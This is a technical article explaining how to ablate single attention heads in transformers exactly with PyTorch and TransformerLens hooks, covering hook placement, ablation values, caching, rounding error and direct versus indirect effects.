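# Exact ablation of attention heads with hooks in transformer interpretability

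## Attention heads and what it means to ablate one

An attention head is one of several small units that run in parallel in each attention layer of a transformer, the neural network architecture behind nearly all current language models. Ablating a head means running the trained model with that head's output replaced by some other value and measuring how the predictions change. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained network performs, ablate heads to find which ones a behaviour depends on. They usually do this with a hook, a function attached to a point in the network that can read or overwrite the numbers passing through. The rest of the model then runs as usual on the altered value.

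### What a head computes

A language model splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a running vector, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each attention layer reads this vector and adds something to it, and so does each MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on every position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original encoding and everything the earlier layers have added. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the residual stream is 768 numbers wide. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144.

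Only the attention layers move information from one position to another. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, as a row vector and after the normalisation that GPT-2 applies before each layer. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V.$$

The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ by a dot product. A softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, gives the attention pattern

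$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. In models of the GPT kind a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The head output, $z$, is the weighted sum of the values:

$$z_{h,i} = \sum_j A^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_j .$$

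So the queries and keys settle where a head takes information from, and the values settle what it takes.

In GPT-2 small each $z_h$ has 64 numbers per position, and the layer has to bring these back to the full width of 768. The usual description has the layer lay the outputs of all its heads end to end and multiply the result by one large matrix, the output projection $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head, which turns the multiplication into a sum. With the bias that GPT-2 adds at this point (they leave biases out for simplicity), the layer's output is

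$$y = [z_1, \dots, z_H]\,W_O + b_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} z_h W_{O,h} + b_O .$$

The term $z_h W_{O,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$, the vector it adds to the residual stream. The bias $b_O$ belongs to the whole layer, so ablating any one head leaves it unchanged.

Single-head ablation replaces one term in this sum. The other eleven terms keep exactly the same values, because all the heads in a layer take the same input $x$ and none uses another's output.

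Later layers read the altered residual stream, and both their attention patterns and their MLPs respond to it nonlinearly. Adding up the contributions of individual components therefore cannot replace running the model with the head ablated. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, split a model's output scores into a sum of terms, one per head or MLP, and note that each term covers only the direct effect of its component, not its influence on what later layers compute. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by how far their contributions point towards one answer and away from another, but does not assume that these scores add up to the effect of an ablation.

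### Setting a head to a chosen value

Causal inference has a notation for forcing a variable to a value, and it fits the case well. Write

$$\mathrm{do}(z_h := C)$$

for a run in which the output of head $h$ takes the value $C$, whatever the head would otherwise have computed. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, treats a trained network as a deterministic causal model, with the activations as its variables and the steps of the forward computation as its equations. An intervention cuts the links that lead into the chosen variable and sends the new value to everything downstream. Asiaee defines this for single units of a feed-forward network, but a head output is a node in the same sort of graph and the definition carries over. The claim is modest: the notation describes causes within the computation, and implies nothing about causes in the world that the text describes.

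In the head's own layer the consequence is a single subtraction and addition:

$$y' = y + (C - z_h)\,W_{O,h}.$$

Zero ablation is the special case $C = 0$, where the layer's output loses only the head's contribution. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* define ablation on the contribution instead of on $z_h$. The two definitions agree for zero ablation, since zero times $W_{O,h}$ is zero. They also agree when the replacement is an average, because the projection is linear and the average of the projected vectors equals the projection of their average. The hook's position matters because the replacement has to act on one head's term before the heads are mixed.

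If $C$ is one fixed vector, the same for every input and position, the ablated model is equivalent to a smaller network. The term $C\,W_{O,h}$ is then constant, so one can delete the head and use the bias $b_O + C\,W_{O,h}$ instead. (Asiaee proves the corresponding result for single units.) *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, a survey by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), distinguishes ablation, which physically removes a component, from activation patching, which replaces its activations with others. This distinction is less sharp in a network that sums the outputs of its heads, because removing a head gives the same output as replacing its activations with zeros, which is the case $C = 0$.

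Anyone who ablates a head makes two choices, and they are independent of each other.

One choice is where to run the intervention. A researcher can run it in the original model, with a hook. Or the run can take place in a model in which a learned replacement stands in for some of the original parts; a transcoder, for instance, is a network trained to imitate an MLP in a form that is easier to read. It is also possible not to run the ablated model at all, and to estimate the result from a gradient, the slope of the output measure $m$ at the head's normal value:

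$$m\big(\mathrm{do}(z_h := C)\big) - m \;\approx\; (C - z_h)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_h}.$$

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) object to using gradients to measure a component's importance, because gradients are local and can give a poor estimate of the effect of a large change to the component in a highly nonlinear model.

The other choice is the value of $C$. Common options are zero, the head's average output over a stated set of inputs (mean ablation), and the head's output on another, randomly drawn input (resampling ablation). These options test somewhat different things about the model, but both a hook and the gradient formula can use any of them, so "exact" describes only the first choice. An exact run gives what the original model computes when $z_h$ equals $C$, up to numerical precision, whether or not $C$ is a sensible value to insert.

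An ablation can cover a head at every token position or at only one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) work with pairs of a head and a position, so they can ablate a head at the last token and leave it intact elsewhere.

### Two tasks and four measures

Most evidence on head ablation comes from small, artificial tasks in which the answer already appears in the prompt. These tasks are good tests of attention because only an attention layer can carry the answer from its earlier position to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

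In the induction task, a sequence contains a token A followed by B, and when A appears again, the correct continuation is B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. It attends to the token that came after the previous A and raises that token's score as the next one. Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help. In the small models where they could trace the mechanism, it takes two heads in different layers, and the earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, uses a compact version with four common English words, a full stop, and then the first three words again. The model should predict the fourth.

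Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". Wang and colleagues built the task from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. A simple way to solve it is to collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses to do this.

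Measuring the effect of an ablation requires a number for how well the model performs. A model's raw output is a list of scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Papers commonly use four measures based on these logits or probabilities.

Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model's top-scoring token is correct. Huang's arithmetic prompts can have answers several tokens long, and Huang counts an answer as correct only if every token matches.

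Log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer, summed over the answer's tokens if it has more than one. It is measured in nats and is never above zero. It can change even when the top-scoring token stays the same.

Logit difference compares the right answer with one particular wrong answer. On the IOI prompt above it is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) = \log\frac{p(\text{John})}{p(\text{Mary})},$$

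where the second equality holds because the softmax divides both by the same total. Over 100,000 examples Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small. On a prompt with exactly that value the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name to the other name in 99.3% of cases, yet gave it a probability of only 49% on average, with the rest spread over all other tokens. The two figures do not conflict, but someone who reported only one of them would leave a very different impression of how well the model does the task.

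A logit difference is also a steadier measure than a probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does without a right answer. It compares the whole distribution over next tokens before and after the ablation,

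$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{P'(t)},$$

with $P$ from the original run and $P'$ from the ablated one. It is zero if the ablation changed nothing and grows as the distributions part. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use it in this form, with the unaltered run as the reference. It cannot tell damage from improvement, since any change in the prediction makes it larger.

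For the other three measures, the effect of an ablation is the original model's average score minus the ablated model's average score on the same prompts. A positive effect means the model did worse without the head's normal output. Li and Janson subtract in the opposite order because they measure a loss, which rises as performance falls.

### From pruning to causal tests

Head ablation began as a way to test whether models have more heads than they need. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's term in the sum by a variable $\xi_h$, set to 1 for a normal run and 0 to mask the head. Masking in this sense is the same as zero ablation. They tested it on an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per layer and on BERT, a Google language model with 144 heads, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

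Most heads could be removed one at a time with little effect. The translation model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. Only 8 of them made a statistically significant difference when removed, and for four of those the translations got better. The largest loss from removing any one head was 0.53 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from a starting score of 36.05. Michel and colleagues limited their conclusion accordingly, calling most heads redundant "given the rest of the model".

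That qualification matters when several heads are removed together. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance dropped noticeably, but beyond that it fell steeply. Reducing the translation model's last encoder-decoder attention layer to a single head lowered its score by at least 13.5 BLEU points. A small effect from removing one head therefore doesn't show that the head does nothing, since other heads may do the same work.

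Michel and colleagues chose the order of removal in that experiment by scoring each head by the average size of the slope of the loss with respect to its switch. This takes one forward and one backward pass for all heads at once, whereas masking takes a separate evaluation for each head. The paper also measured single-head effects directly, using zero ablation in the original model. Pruning worked better in the gradient order than in the order of those measured effects. This supports using gradients to choose which heads to discard together, but it does not test how closely they predict the effect of removing any one head.

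In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian translation model, which lowered its score by 0.15 BLEU. They used gates that the model learns during training, with a penalty for each gate left open. The last heads to be removed were specialised ones, often with a recognisable linguistic role. This much larger share is hard to compare with the 20% reported by Michel and colleagues, because a model trained with gates can adapt to the loss of heads, unlike a finished model whose heads are masked.

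Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review from January of that year, describe how such experiments became a tool for explanation. Early work on transformers plotted attention patterns and read them as accounts of what a model was doing. Then critics showed that very different patterns could lead to the same prediction, and that the tokens with the most attention were often not the ones that mattered to the output. A pattern that makes sense to a human reader might play no part in the result, and to find out, someone had to change the head and look. (The review is less reliable on the numbers. It credits Michel and colleagues with showing that 70–90% of BERT's heads are removable, well above the 40% in their own pruning results.)

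An average over a whole test set suits pruning, because the aim is a smaller model that still works, but it is a poor measure of a head that matters only for one kind of sentence. Causal studies therefore switched to narrow tasks and to claims about particular heads. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations across 34 transformers to test whether induction heads explain why models get better at prediction as a text goes on. They consider the evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large ones. Wang and colleagues instead ablated everything outside their 26 heads, to test whether those heads could do the IOI task alone.

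## How a hook removes a single head

Most research on head ablation uses models written in PyTorch, a software library that builds a network out of modules. A module may be a whole attention layer or a single matrix multiplication, and each one has a method, `forward`, that computes its output from its input. A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a module, and PyTorch calls the hook whenever that module runs. If the hook returns a tensor (an array of numbers), the model continues with that tensor instead of the original, and its code and weights don't change.

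### Hooks in plain PyTorch

A forward hook runs after `forward` and receives the module, its input and its output. If it returns a value, this value replaces the output. It can also edit the input, but by then `forward` has already run, so the edit has no effect on the module's own calculation, as PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register module forward hook* points out. A forward pre-hook runs before `forward`, receives the module and its input, and can return a different input. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_pre_hook*, it gets only the arguments that the calling code passes by position, not those passed by name. (Both pages describe global hooks, which run for every module. To ablate a head, one uses the equivalent methods that attach a hook to one module.)

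The replacement has to happen before the output projection $W_O$ mixes the heads. In Hugging Face's widely used implementation of GPT-2, the output projection is a module of its own, `c_proj`, so a pre-hook on it receives the head outputs while they are still separate. In GPT-2 small this tensor has the shape [batch, position, 768], where the batch is the set of prompts in the run. Counting from zero, head $h$ occupies channels $64h$ to $64h + 63$. The following code removes head 3 of layer 5:

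```python
layer, head, d_head = 5, 3, 64
proj = model.transformer.h[layer].attn.c_proj

def remove_head(module, args):
    z = args[0].clone()                  # [batch, position, 768]
    z[..., head * d_head:(head + 1) * d_head] = 0
    return (z,)

handle = proj.register_forward_pre_hook(remove_head)
try:
    ablated_logits = model(input_ids).logits
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

Registering the hook returns a handle, and calling `remove()` on the handle detaches the hook. The `finally` block calls `remove()` even if the run fails.

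The function copies the tensor before writing to it. Without the copy, the zeros would overwrite the original numbers in memory, and anything else that refers to them would change too. For the same reason, a hook that writes into a tensor can alter the run even if it returns nothing, although returning nothing normally leaves the value unchanged.

Other kinds of ablation change only the line that assigns zero. Mean ablation assigns the head's 64 average values instead, and resampling ablation assigns the head's output from another prompt, which a read-only hook has to save in an earlier run. Writing to `z[:, -1, ...]` instead of `z[..., ...]` limits the ablation to the last token position.

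### The same ablation in TransformerLens

TransformerLens is an open-source library that adds named hook points to a model. Each hook point is a module that returns its input unchanged, so it does nothing until someone attaches a function to it. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that the library uses PyTorch's own hooks underneath. With it, removing head 3 of layer 5 takes a few lines:

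```python
def remove_head(z, hook):                # [batch, position, head, d_head]
    z = z.clone()
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0
    return z

ablated_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", remove_head)]
)
```

The activation has a separate axis for heads here, so there are no channel numbers to work out. The library also detaches the hook when the run ends. Hooks that a researcher adds with `add_hook` stay in place until a call to `remove_all_hook_fns()`, and removing a permanent hook also requires passing `including_permanent=True`. Forgotten hooks can ruin a sweep over many heads. If a loop ablates all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn without detaching the hooks, the tenth run has ten heads ablated, and any later run meant to be normal has all 144 ablated.

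In the library's source code, which TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026) reproduces, the layer passes the head outputs through `hook_z` before multiplying them by $W_O$. Another hook point, `hook_result`, gives access to each head's contribution $z_h W_{O,h}$ before the layer adds the contributions up. But the library computes the separate contributions only when `use_attn_result` is on, because they take up a lot of memory. In GPT-2 small they come to 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers per position in each layer, compared with 768 for the head outputs.

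Version 3 of the library wraps Hugging Face models instead of rebuilding them. In that version, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module* defines `hook_z` as another name for the input of the output projection, which is the same tensor the pre-hook changes in the plain PyTorch code. It helps to print the tensor's shape before slicing it, because if the library has not yet split the 768 channels into heads, `z[:, :, 3] = 0` zeroes a single channel without raising an error. The four-index form used above would raise one immediately.

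The older hook names become available in what TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* calls compatibility mode. By default, this mode also rewrites the weights into a form that is easier to analyse. The rewritten model makes the same predictions, apart from a constant shift in the logits that cancels in the softmax, but one of the changes affects what zero ablation means. GPT-2 adds a bias $b_{V,h}$ to every value vector of head $h$. Since the attention weights at each position add up to one, the bias passes straight through to the head output:

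$$z_{h,i} = \sum_j A^{h}_{ij}\, x_j W_{V,h} + b_{V,h}.$$

The rewriting moves this constant into the bias of the whole layer, so `hook_z` holds $z_h - b_{V,h}$. Setting that to zero is the same as setting the original $z_h$ to $b_{V,h}$. The two pieces of code above can therefore give different results for the same head of the same model, even though both are correct. Mean and resampling ablation don't have this problem, because the replacement value shifts by the same constant as the value it replaces. Passing `no_processing=True` turns the rewriting off, so that zero ablation sets the original $z_h$ to zero.

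### Before or after the output projection

A small example shows why the hook has to come before $W_O$. Suppose a layer has two heads, and at some position each outputs a single number, 2 for head 1 and 3 for head 2. The output projection has two rows, $(1, 1)$ for head 1 and $(-1, 2)$ for head 2, and there is no bias. The layer's output is

$$y = 2\,(1,\,1) + 3\,(-1,\,2) = (-1,\,8).$$

| Intervention | Layer output | Change |
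|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 8) | |
| Set head 1 to zero before the projection | (−3, 6) | (−2, −2) |
| Set head 2 to zero before the projection | (2, 2) | (+3, −6) |
| Set the first channel to zero after the projection | (0, 8) | (+1, 0) |

Zeroing the first channel after the projection doesn't remove either head. It removes the 2 from head 1 and the −3 from head 2 in that channel, but leaves the 2 from head 1 and the 6 from head 2 in the second channel. Changing the value of one head alone could not produce the resulting output, (0, 8). Head 1, for example, would have to be 3 for the first channel and 2 for the second.

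In GPT-2, it is easy to zero a head's slice after the output projection $W_O$ instead of before it. A forward hook on the whole attention layer receives the projected output, which is 768 numbers wide, the same as the 12 head outputs side by side. Zeroing the slice for "head 3" in this tensor therefore causes no error, and the predictions change. But after the projection, those 64 channels contain something from all 12 heads and from the layer's bias. Zeroing them deletes all of that and leaves whatever head 3 added to the other 704 channels. This would amount to removing the head only if $W_O$ gave every head its own block of output channels, which nothing in training makes it do.

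Huang found this mistake in existing code during an audit and measured how much it matters in GPT-2 small, using the four-word copying task. For each of the 144 heads, Huang zeroed the slice once before the projection and once after it, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and no head was among the five with the largest effects under both placements.

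Two lists of five heads drawn at random from 144 would have no head in common about 84% of the time. The lack of overlap therefore means only that the wrong hook's ranking is almost no use for predicting the right one, not that the wrong hook systematically picks out unimportant heads. The effects under the two placements differed by 0.067 nats per head on average. This is about a sixth of the mean effect of the five selected heads, 0.412 nats, though Huang calls the two comparable. A fairer comparison is with a randomly chosen head, whose removal has an average effect of about 0.03 nats, so the typical error is more than twice the typical effect.

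Huang repeated the comparison on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 6 layers and 72 heads. The correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again shared no head. Both tests used the same task and models from the same family, so the size of the error for other tasks and model families is an open question. The algebra does imply some error in any model whose output projection mixes the heads.

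A hook after the projection is still suitable for ablating a whole attention layer, or all the heads at one position, because the projection mixes heads but not positions. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used both placements on a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They tested one of the model's three heads by replacing that head's output before $W_O$. To test one block of table columns, they replaced the attention layer's entire output at that block's position, after $W_O$, and they treat the result as the combined effect of all three heads.

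Not every library has a hook point for the head outputs, $z$. The *Hook Point Reference and Intervention Walkthrough* for candle-mi, an interpretability library in Rust, lists hook points for the queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the attention layer's output after the projection, but none for $z$. Zeroing the layer's output removes every head in the layer, so a researcher who wants to remove only one has to intervene on that head's attention weights.

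### Attention weights and head outputs

Hooks can also change a head's attention weights, which is usually a different experiment from ablating the head. A hook that replaces the whole output $z_h$ removes everything the head computed from the current input. If the hook replaces only the weights $A^h$, the value vectors stay the same, so the head still carries information about the input, but from other positions or in other proportions.

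A researcher can also change a head's attention weights by intervening before or after the softmax. Suppose a head gives three earlier tokens the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the researcher wants to stop it from attending to the first. Setting that token's score to minus infinity before the softmax redistributes its weight among the other tokens, giving 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Setting its weight to zero after the softmax gives 0, 0.3 and 0.2. This leaves the other two weights unchanged, but the total is now 0.5 instead of 1, which never happens in a normal run. In TransformerLens, the hook points are `hook_attn_scores` before the softmax and `hook_pattern` after it.

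Changing a head's attention weights amounts to zero ablation if all of them are set to zero after the softmax, because the weighted sum is then zero too, so $z_h = 0$. With candle-mi, one can therefore save a layer's attention pattern, set one head's part of it to zero and put the edited pattern back in a new run. Trying this before the softmax is riskier, because if every score in a row is minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero and returns "not a number". TransformerLens replaces such values with zeros, so the result is still a zero ablation, but without this safeguard the invalid values would spread through the rest of the run. Mean ablation can't be done by changing the weights, since in general no set of weights turns the current value vectors into the head's average output.

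Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, used both kinds of intervention on Laya, a model with 28 layers of 16 heads. Laya answers a question by choosing among options that each have a name and a description, and it computes each option's score from a marker token placed before the option. When they attached the names to the wrong descriptions, their fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the correct name over the one with the correct description in 66.9% of 320 cases. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%. When they instead replaced the output of one head at a time with its mean, the largest effect was 8.8 points.

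These results are compatible. Blocking attention closed a single route in all 64 heads of the four layers, while ablating a head removed its entire output but left the other heads untouched. If many heads read the option's name, losing any one of them would make little difference.

### Grouped-query attention, fused kernels and cached generation

In GPT-2, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Sebastian Raschka explains that this design reduces the number of keys and values the model has to store while it generates text.

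Sharing keys and values between heads affects hooks on those tensors but not hooks on head outputs. In a model with 32 heads and 8 sets of keys and values, the value tensor has only 8 slots, and each slot serves four heads. Zeroing slot 3 therefore disables heads 12 to 15, counting from zero. The head outputs still have one slot per head, because each head has its own queries and so its own attention pattern. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) shows the library copying the shared keys and values out to all the heads just before it uses them. The library's `ungroup_grouped_query_attention` setting makes the copies earlier, so that hooks can change one head's keys or values separately. The pre-hook from the plain PyTorch code needs only a new module name (usually `o_proj`) and the right head size. Reading the size from the model's configuration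 is safer than dividing the model's width by the number of heads, which gives the wrong answer for some models.

A hook can't edit attention weights inside a fused kernel such as FlashAttention, which computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum in one operation on the graphics processor and never stores the full attention pattern. The kernel does return the head outputs, so a pre-hook on the output projection still works. To change the weights, a researcher has to switch to a slower implementation, often called eager attention, that carries out the steps one by one. Khan and colleagues did this for Laya. For one family of models, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* describes a similar solution, in which the library recomputes attention itself and runs a hook at each stage. Fused and eager attention round numbers slightly differently, so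 the normal run and the ablated run should use the same implementation.

When a model generates text, it usually caches the keys and values of earlier positions, so each step after the first computes only the newest position. The hook runs once per step, receiving the head outputs for the whole prompt on the first step and for one new token on each later step. A hook that ablates the head at position 7 would fail on the second step, because the tensor then has only one position. A hook that ablates it at the last position would affect the end of the prompt and then every token the model generates.

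The cache can also carry effects from one run into another. Ablating a head in layer 5 changes the keys and values of every later layer, but not those of layer 5 itself, which the layer computes from its input. If a researcher attaches the hook after the model has processed the prompt, the cache still holds the later layers' keys and values from the intact model, so the ablation is only partial. If the researcher removes the hook but keeps the cache, the ablation still affects what should be a normal run. Each condition therefore needs its own cache, filled from the start of the prompt. Hooks on keys and values also require separate caches, because TransformerLens runs these hooks before it adds the new keys and values to the cache, and an edited value stays there after the hook is removed.

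Some models run the same layer more than once in a single pass. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, study one with 28 distinct layers, eight of which run twice, so a token goes through 36 layers in all. A hook on a repeated layer would remove the head both times the layer runs. To remove it in only one of those runs, the hook function would have to count its own calls.

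### Testing the hook

A misplaced hook also runs without errors and changes the predictions, so a few simple tests are needed to check whether the ablation worked.

An identity hook returns the tensor it received, so adding one should leave the model's logits unchanged. Khan and colleagues ran a version of this test by replacing a layer's activations with themselves, and the difference was 0.0. They had also rewritten Laya's attention function, so they compared the rewritten model with the original on 48 items. The logits differed by at most 0.00006, and the top-scoring option was the same every time. Every head's attention weights also added up to one, as they should after a softmax. These tests show that the added code doesn't disturb the model. They don't show which head an ablation removes, since an identity hook would pass whether it was placed before or after the output projection.

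Checking that a hook has removed a single head requires looking at the tensor that enters the projection. Huang wrote tests that run on a small GPT-2 model before the main experiment. They check that the pre-hook sets the requested head's slice to zero and leaves every other channel unchanged, and that detaching the hook restores the original output exactly. Another test confirms that a misplaced hook changes the logits but not the input to the projection.

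Another check uses the formula for single-head ablation. If the replacement value is $C$, the attention layer's output should change by $(C - z_h)\,W_{O,h}$ at each ablated position, up to rounding. One can save $z_h$ in a normal run, compute this vector using the model's weights, and compare it with the change the hook produced. In the two-head example, removing head 1 should change the output by (−2, −2), but the misplaced hook changes it by (+1, 0), so it fails the check. The comparison also catches mistakes that the slice test can miss, such as a wrong head size or a head number counted from one instead of zero, as long as the code does not take $W_{O,h}$ from the slice it is testing.

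## What makes the intervention exact, and what exactness leaves open

Ablating an attention head with a correctly placed hook is exact in the sense that it computes, rather than estimates, what the trained model outputs when that head's output is replaced by a chosen value. The researcher still has to decide what value to insert and which later parts of the model may respond to the ablation.

### The argument for exactness

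A trained transformer is a fixed graph of computations. Each node in the graph, such as a head output or the residual stream after a layer, is a function of earlier nodes and of weights that no longer change. The same input therefore produces the same value at every node, provided that dropout is off. (Dropout is a training technique that sets random activations to zero.)

The hook sets one node in the computation graph, the head's output, to a chosen value. Anything that doesn't depend on the head, such as the earlier layers and the other heads in its layer, keeps its normal value. The model then computes everything downstream with the same functions and weights as in a normal run, so the final output is what the model's equations give when the head is set to that value.

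Li and Janson write this output as $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, a)$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $x$ is the input, $\mathcal{A}$ is the component, and $a$ is the value that replaces the component's normal value $\mathcal{A}(x)$. Inserting the normal value changes nothing, so $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, \mathcal{A}(x)) = \mathcal{M}(x)$, which is the equality an identity hook tests.

The argument doesn't require a small change, a linear model or a head with a recognisable function. It also holds for components other than heads. In Li and Janson's definition, $\mathcal{A}$ can be a single neuron, a direction in activation space or an entire layer, so exactness is no reason to think that heads are the right units to study.

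A researcher can run a model twice on the same prompt, changing only the head's value. Doctors testing a drug can't observe the same patient both with and without it, so they compare groups of patients, which may differ in other ways. Even with exact effects on 100 prompts, though, a researcher can only estimate the average effect over all prompts of that kind. Resampling ablation adds some chance variation from the choice of replacement.

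Each step of the argument can fail in practice. A hook placed after the output projection changes something other than the head. A cache from a normal run stops the model from recomputing some of the later keys and values. If a trained stand-in such as a transcoder replaces part of the model, the later nodes no longer use the original functions.

### Rounding error

Even a correct hook gives the counterfactual output only up to rounding, because computers store numbers with limited digits. Rounding changes a number by at most about 6 parts in 100 million in the float32 format, and by up to 0.4% in bfloat16, a format common for large models.

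Numerical precision matters when the effect of an ablation is small. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.000002 apart, while bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. In Huang's test on GPT-2 small, removing a randomly chosen head changed the log-probability of the right word by about 0.03 nats on average. If a model outputs a logit of about 20 in bfloat16, a change of 0.03 either disappears or shows up as a jump of 0.125. Converting the logits to float32 afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits.

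Rounding also makes sums depend on the order of their terms. A different batch size or attention implementation can change that order, which can change the last digits of the logits. Khan and colleagues found a difference of this size after rewriting Laya's attention function. One can measure this noise by running the unablated model under both set-ups and comparing the outputs. An ablation effect no larger than that difference could be due to rounding. Accuracy needs particular care because a tiny change can swap the top two tokens when their scores are almost equal.

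### Total, direct and indirect effects

A head can affect the output directly, because its contribution stays in the residual stream and reaches the output layer, and indirectly, by changing what later heads and MLPs compute. These are called direct and indirect effects in causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause acts.

Write $z$ for the head's normal output and $r(z)$ for the outputs of all later heads and MLPs, which depend on $z$. The score is then $m(z, r(z))$, and for a replacement value $a$ the three effects are

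$$\text{total} = m(z, r(z)) - m(a, r(a)),$$
$$\text{direct} = m(z, r(z)) - m(a, r(z)),$$
$$\text{indirect} = m(z, r(z)) - m(z, r(a)).$$

Ordinary head ablation measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, we record the outputs of all later heads and MLPs in a normal run, then hold them at those values while ablating the head. To measure the indirect effect, we leave the head's own contribution in the final residual stream but give the later components the outputs they have in the ablated run. Hooks can do all of this in the original model, so all three measurements can be exact.

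Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the logit difference, and ablating it makes later components add 1.5 more than usual. The direct effect is 2, the indirect effect is −1.5 and the total effect is 0.5. Two people could both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether the head is important, if one measured only the total effect and the other only the direct effect.

In this example the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In a transformer, the effects on the logit difference also add up if one also fixes the scale of the final normalisation, because the logits are otherwise linear in the residual stream. The effects on a probability generally don't add up, because the softmax makes the size of one effect depend on whether the other is present.

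### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

Some experiments hold only part of the later computation fixed. In their study of induction heads, Olsson and colleagues distinguish two ways to zero a head. A full ablation replaces the head's contribution with zeros and lets all later computation change in response. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the researcher first runs the model normally and saves every attention pattern, then runs it again with the head zeroed and all attention patterns fixed to the saved ones. Later heads then attend to the same positions as before, but the values they read there can change.

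| Experiment | Later attention patterns | Later value vectors | Later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ablation | recomputed | recomputed | recomputed |
| Pattern-preserving ablation | held at normal values | recomputed | recomputed |
| Direct effect | held at normal values | have no effect | held at normal values |

Both kinds of ablation use the original weights, and both can be exact. The pattern-preserving version sets all the attention patterns as well as the head, so it excludes any effect the head has by changing where later heads attend.

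That omission is large for the two-head induction mechanism, because the later head uses information copied by the earlier one to find the position it should attend to. Fully ablating the earlier head prevents the later head from finding that position. Under a pattern-preserving ablation, the later head still attends there because its attention pattern comes from the normal run. The pattern-preserving ablation would therefore make the earlier head look far less important for induction than it is.

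Olsson and colleagues base their main results on pattern-preserving ablation. In their small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer, so there are no later patterns to preserve, and ablating these heads has the same effect with or without preserving patterns. In their five- and six-layer models with MLPs, the induction heads are more often in the second-to-last layer, where the two methods can give different results.

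Holding the attention patterns fixed makes each head a linear function of its input. In an attention-only model, ablating a head this way is therefore the same as subtracting from the logits every term that contains the head, as Olsson and colleagues point out, apart from the rescaling done by normalisation. The equivalence does not hold in ordinary transformers because their MLPs are nonlinear.

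In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found that the two methods gave similar results. They studied how well language models predict how long people take to read each word, and tested whether specialised heads make that prediction worse. They ablated heads one at a time in small GPT-2 models and in three Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. They report the pattern-preserving results and mention the agreement in one sentence, without figures.

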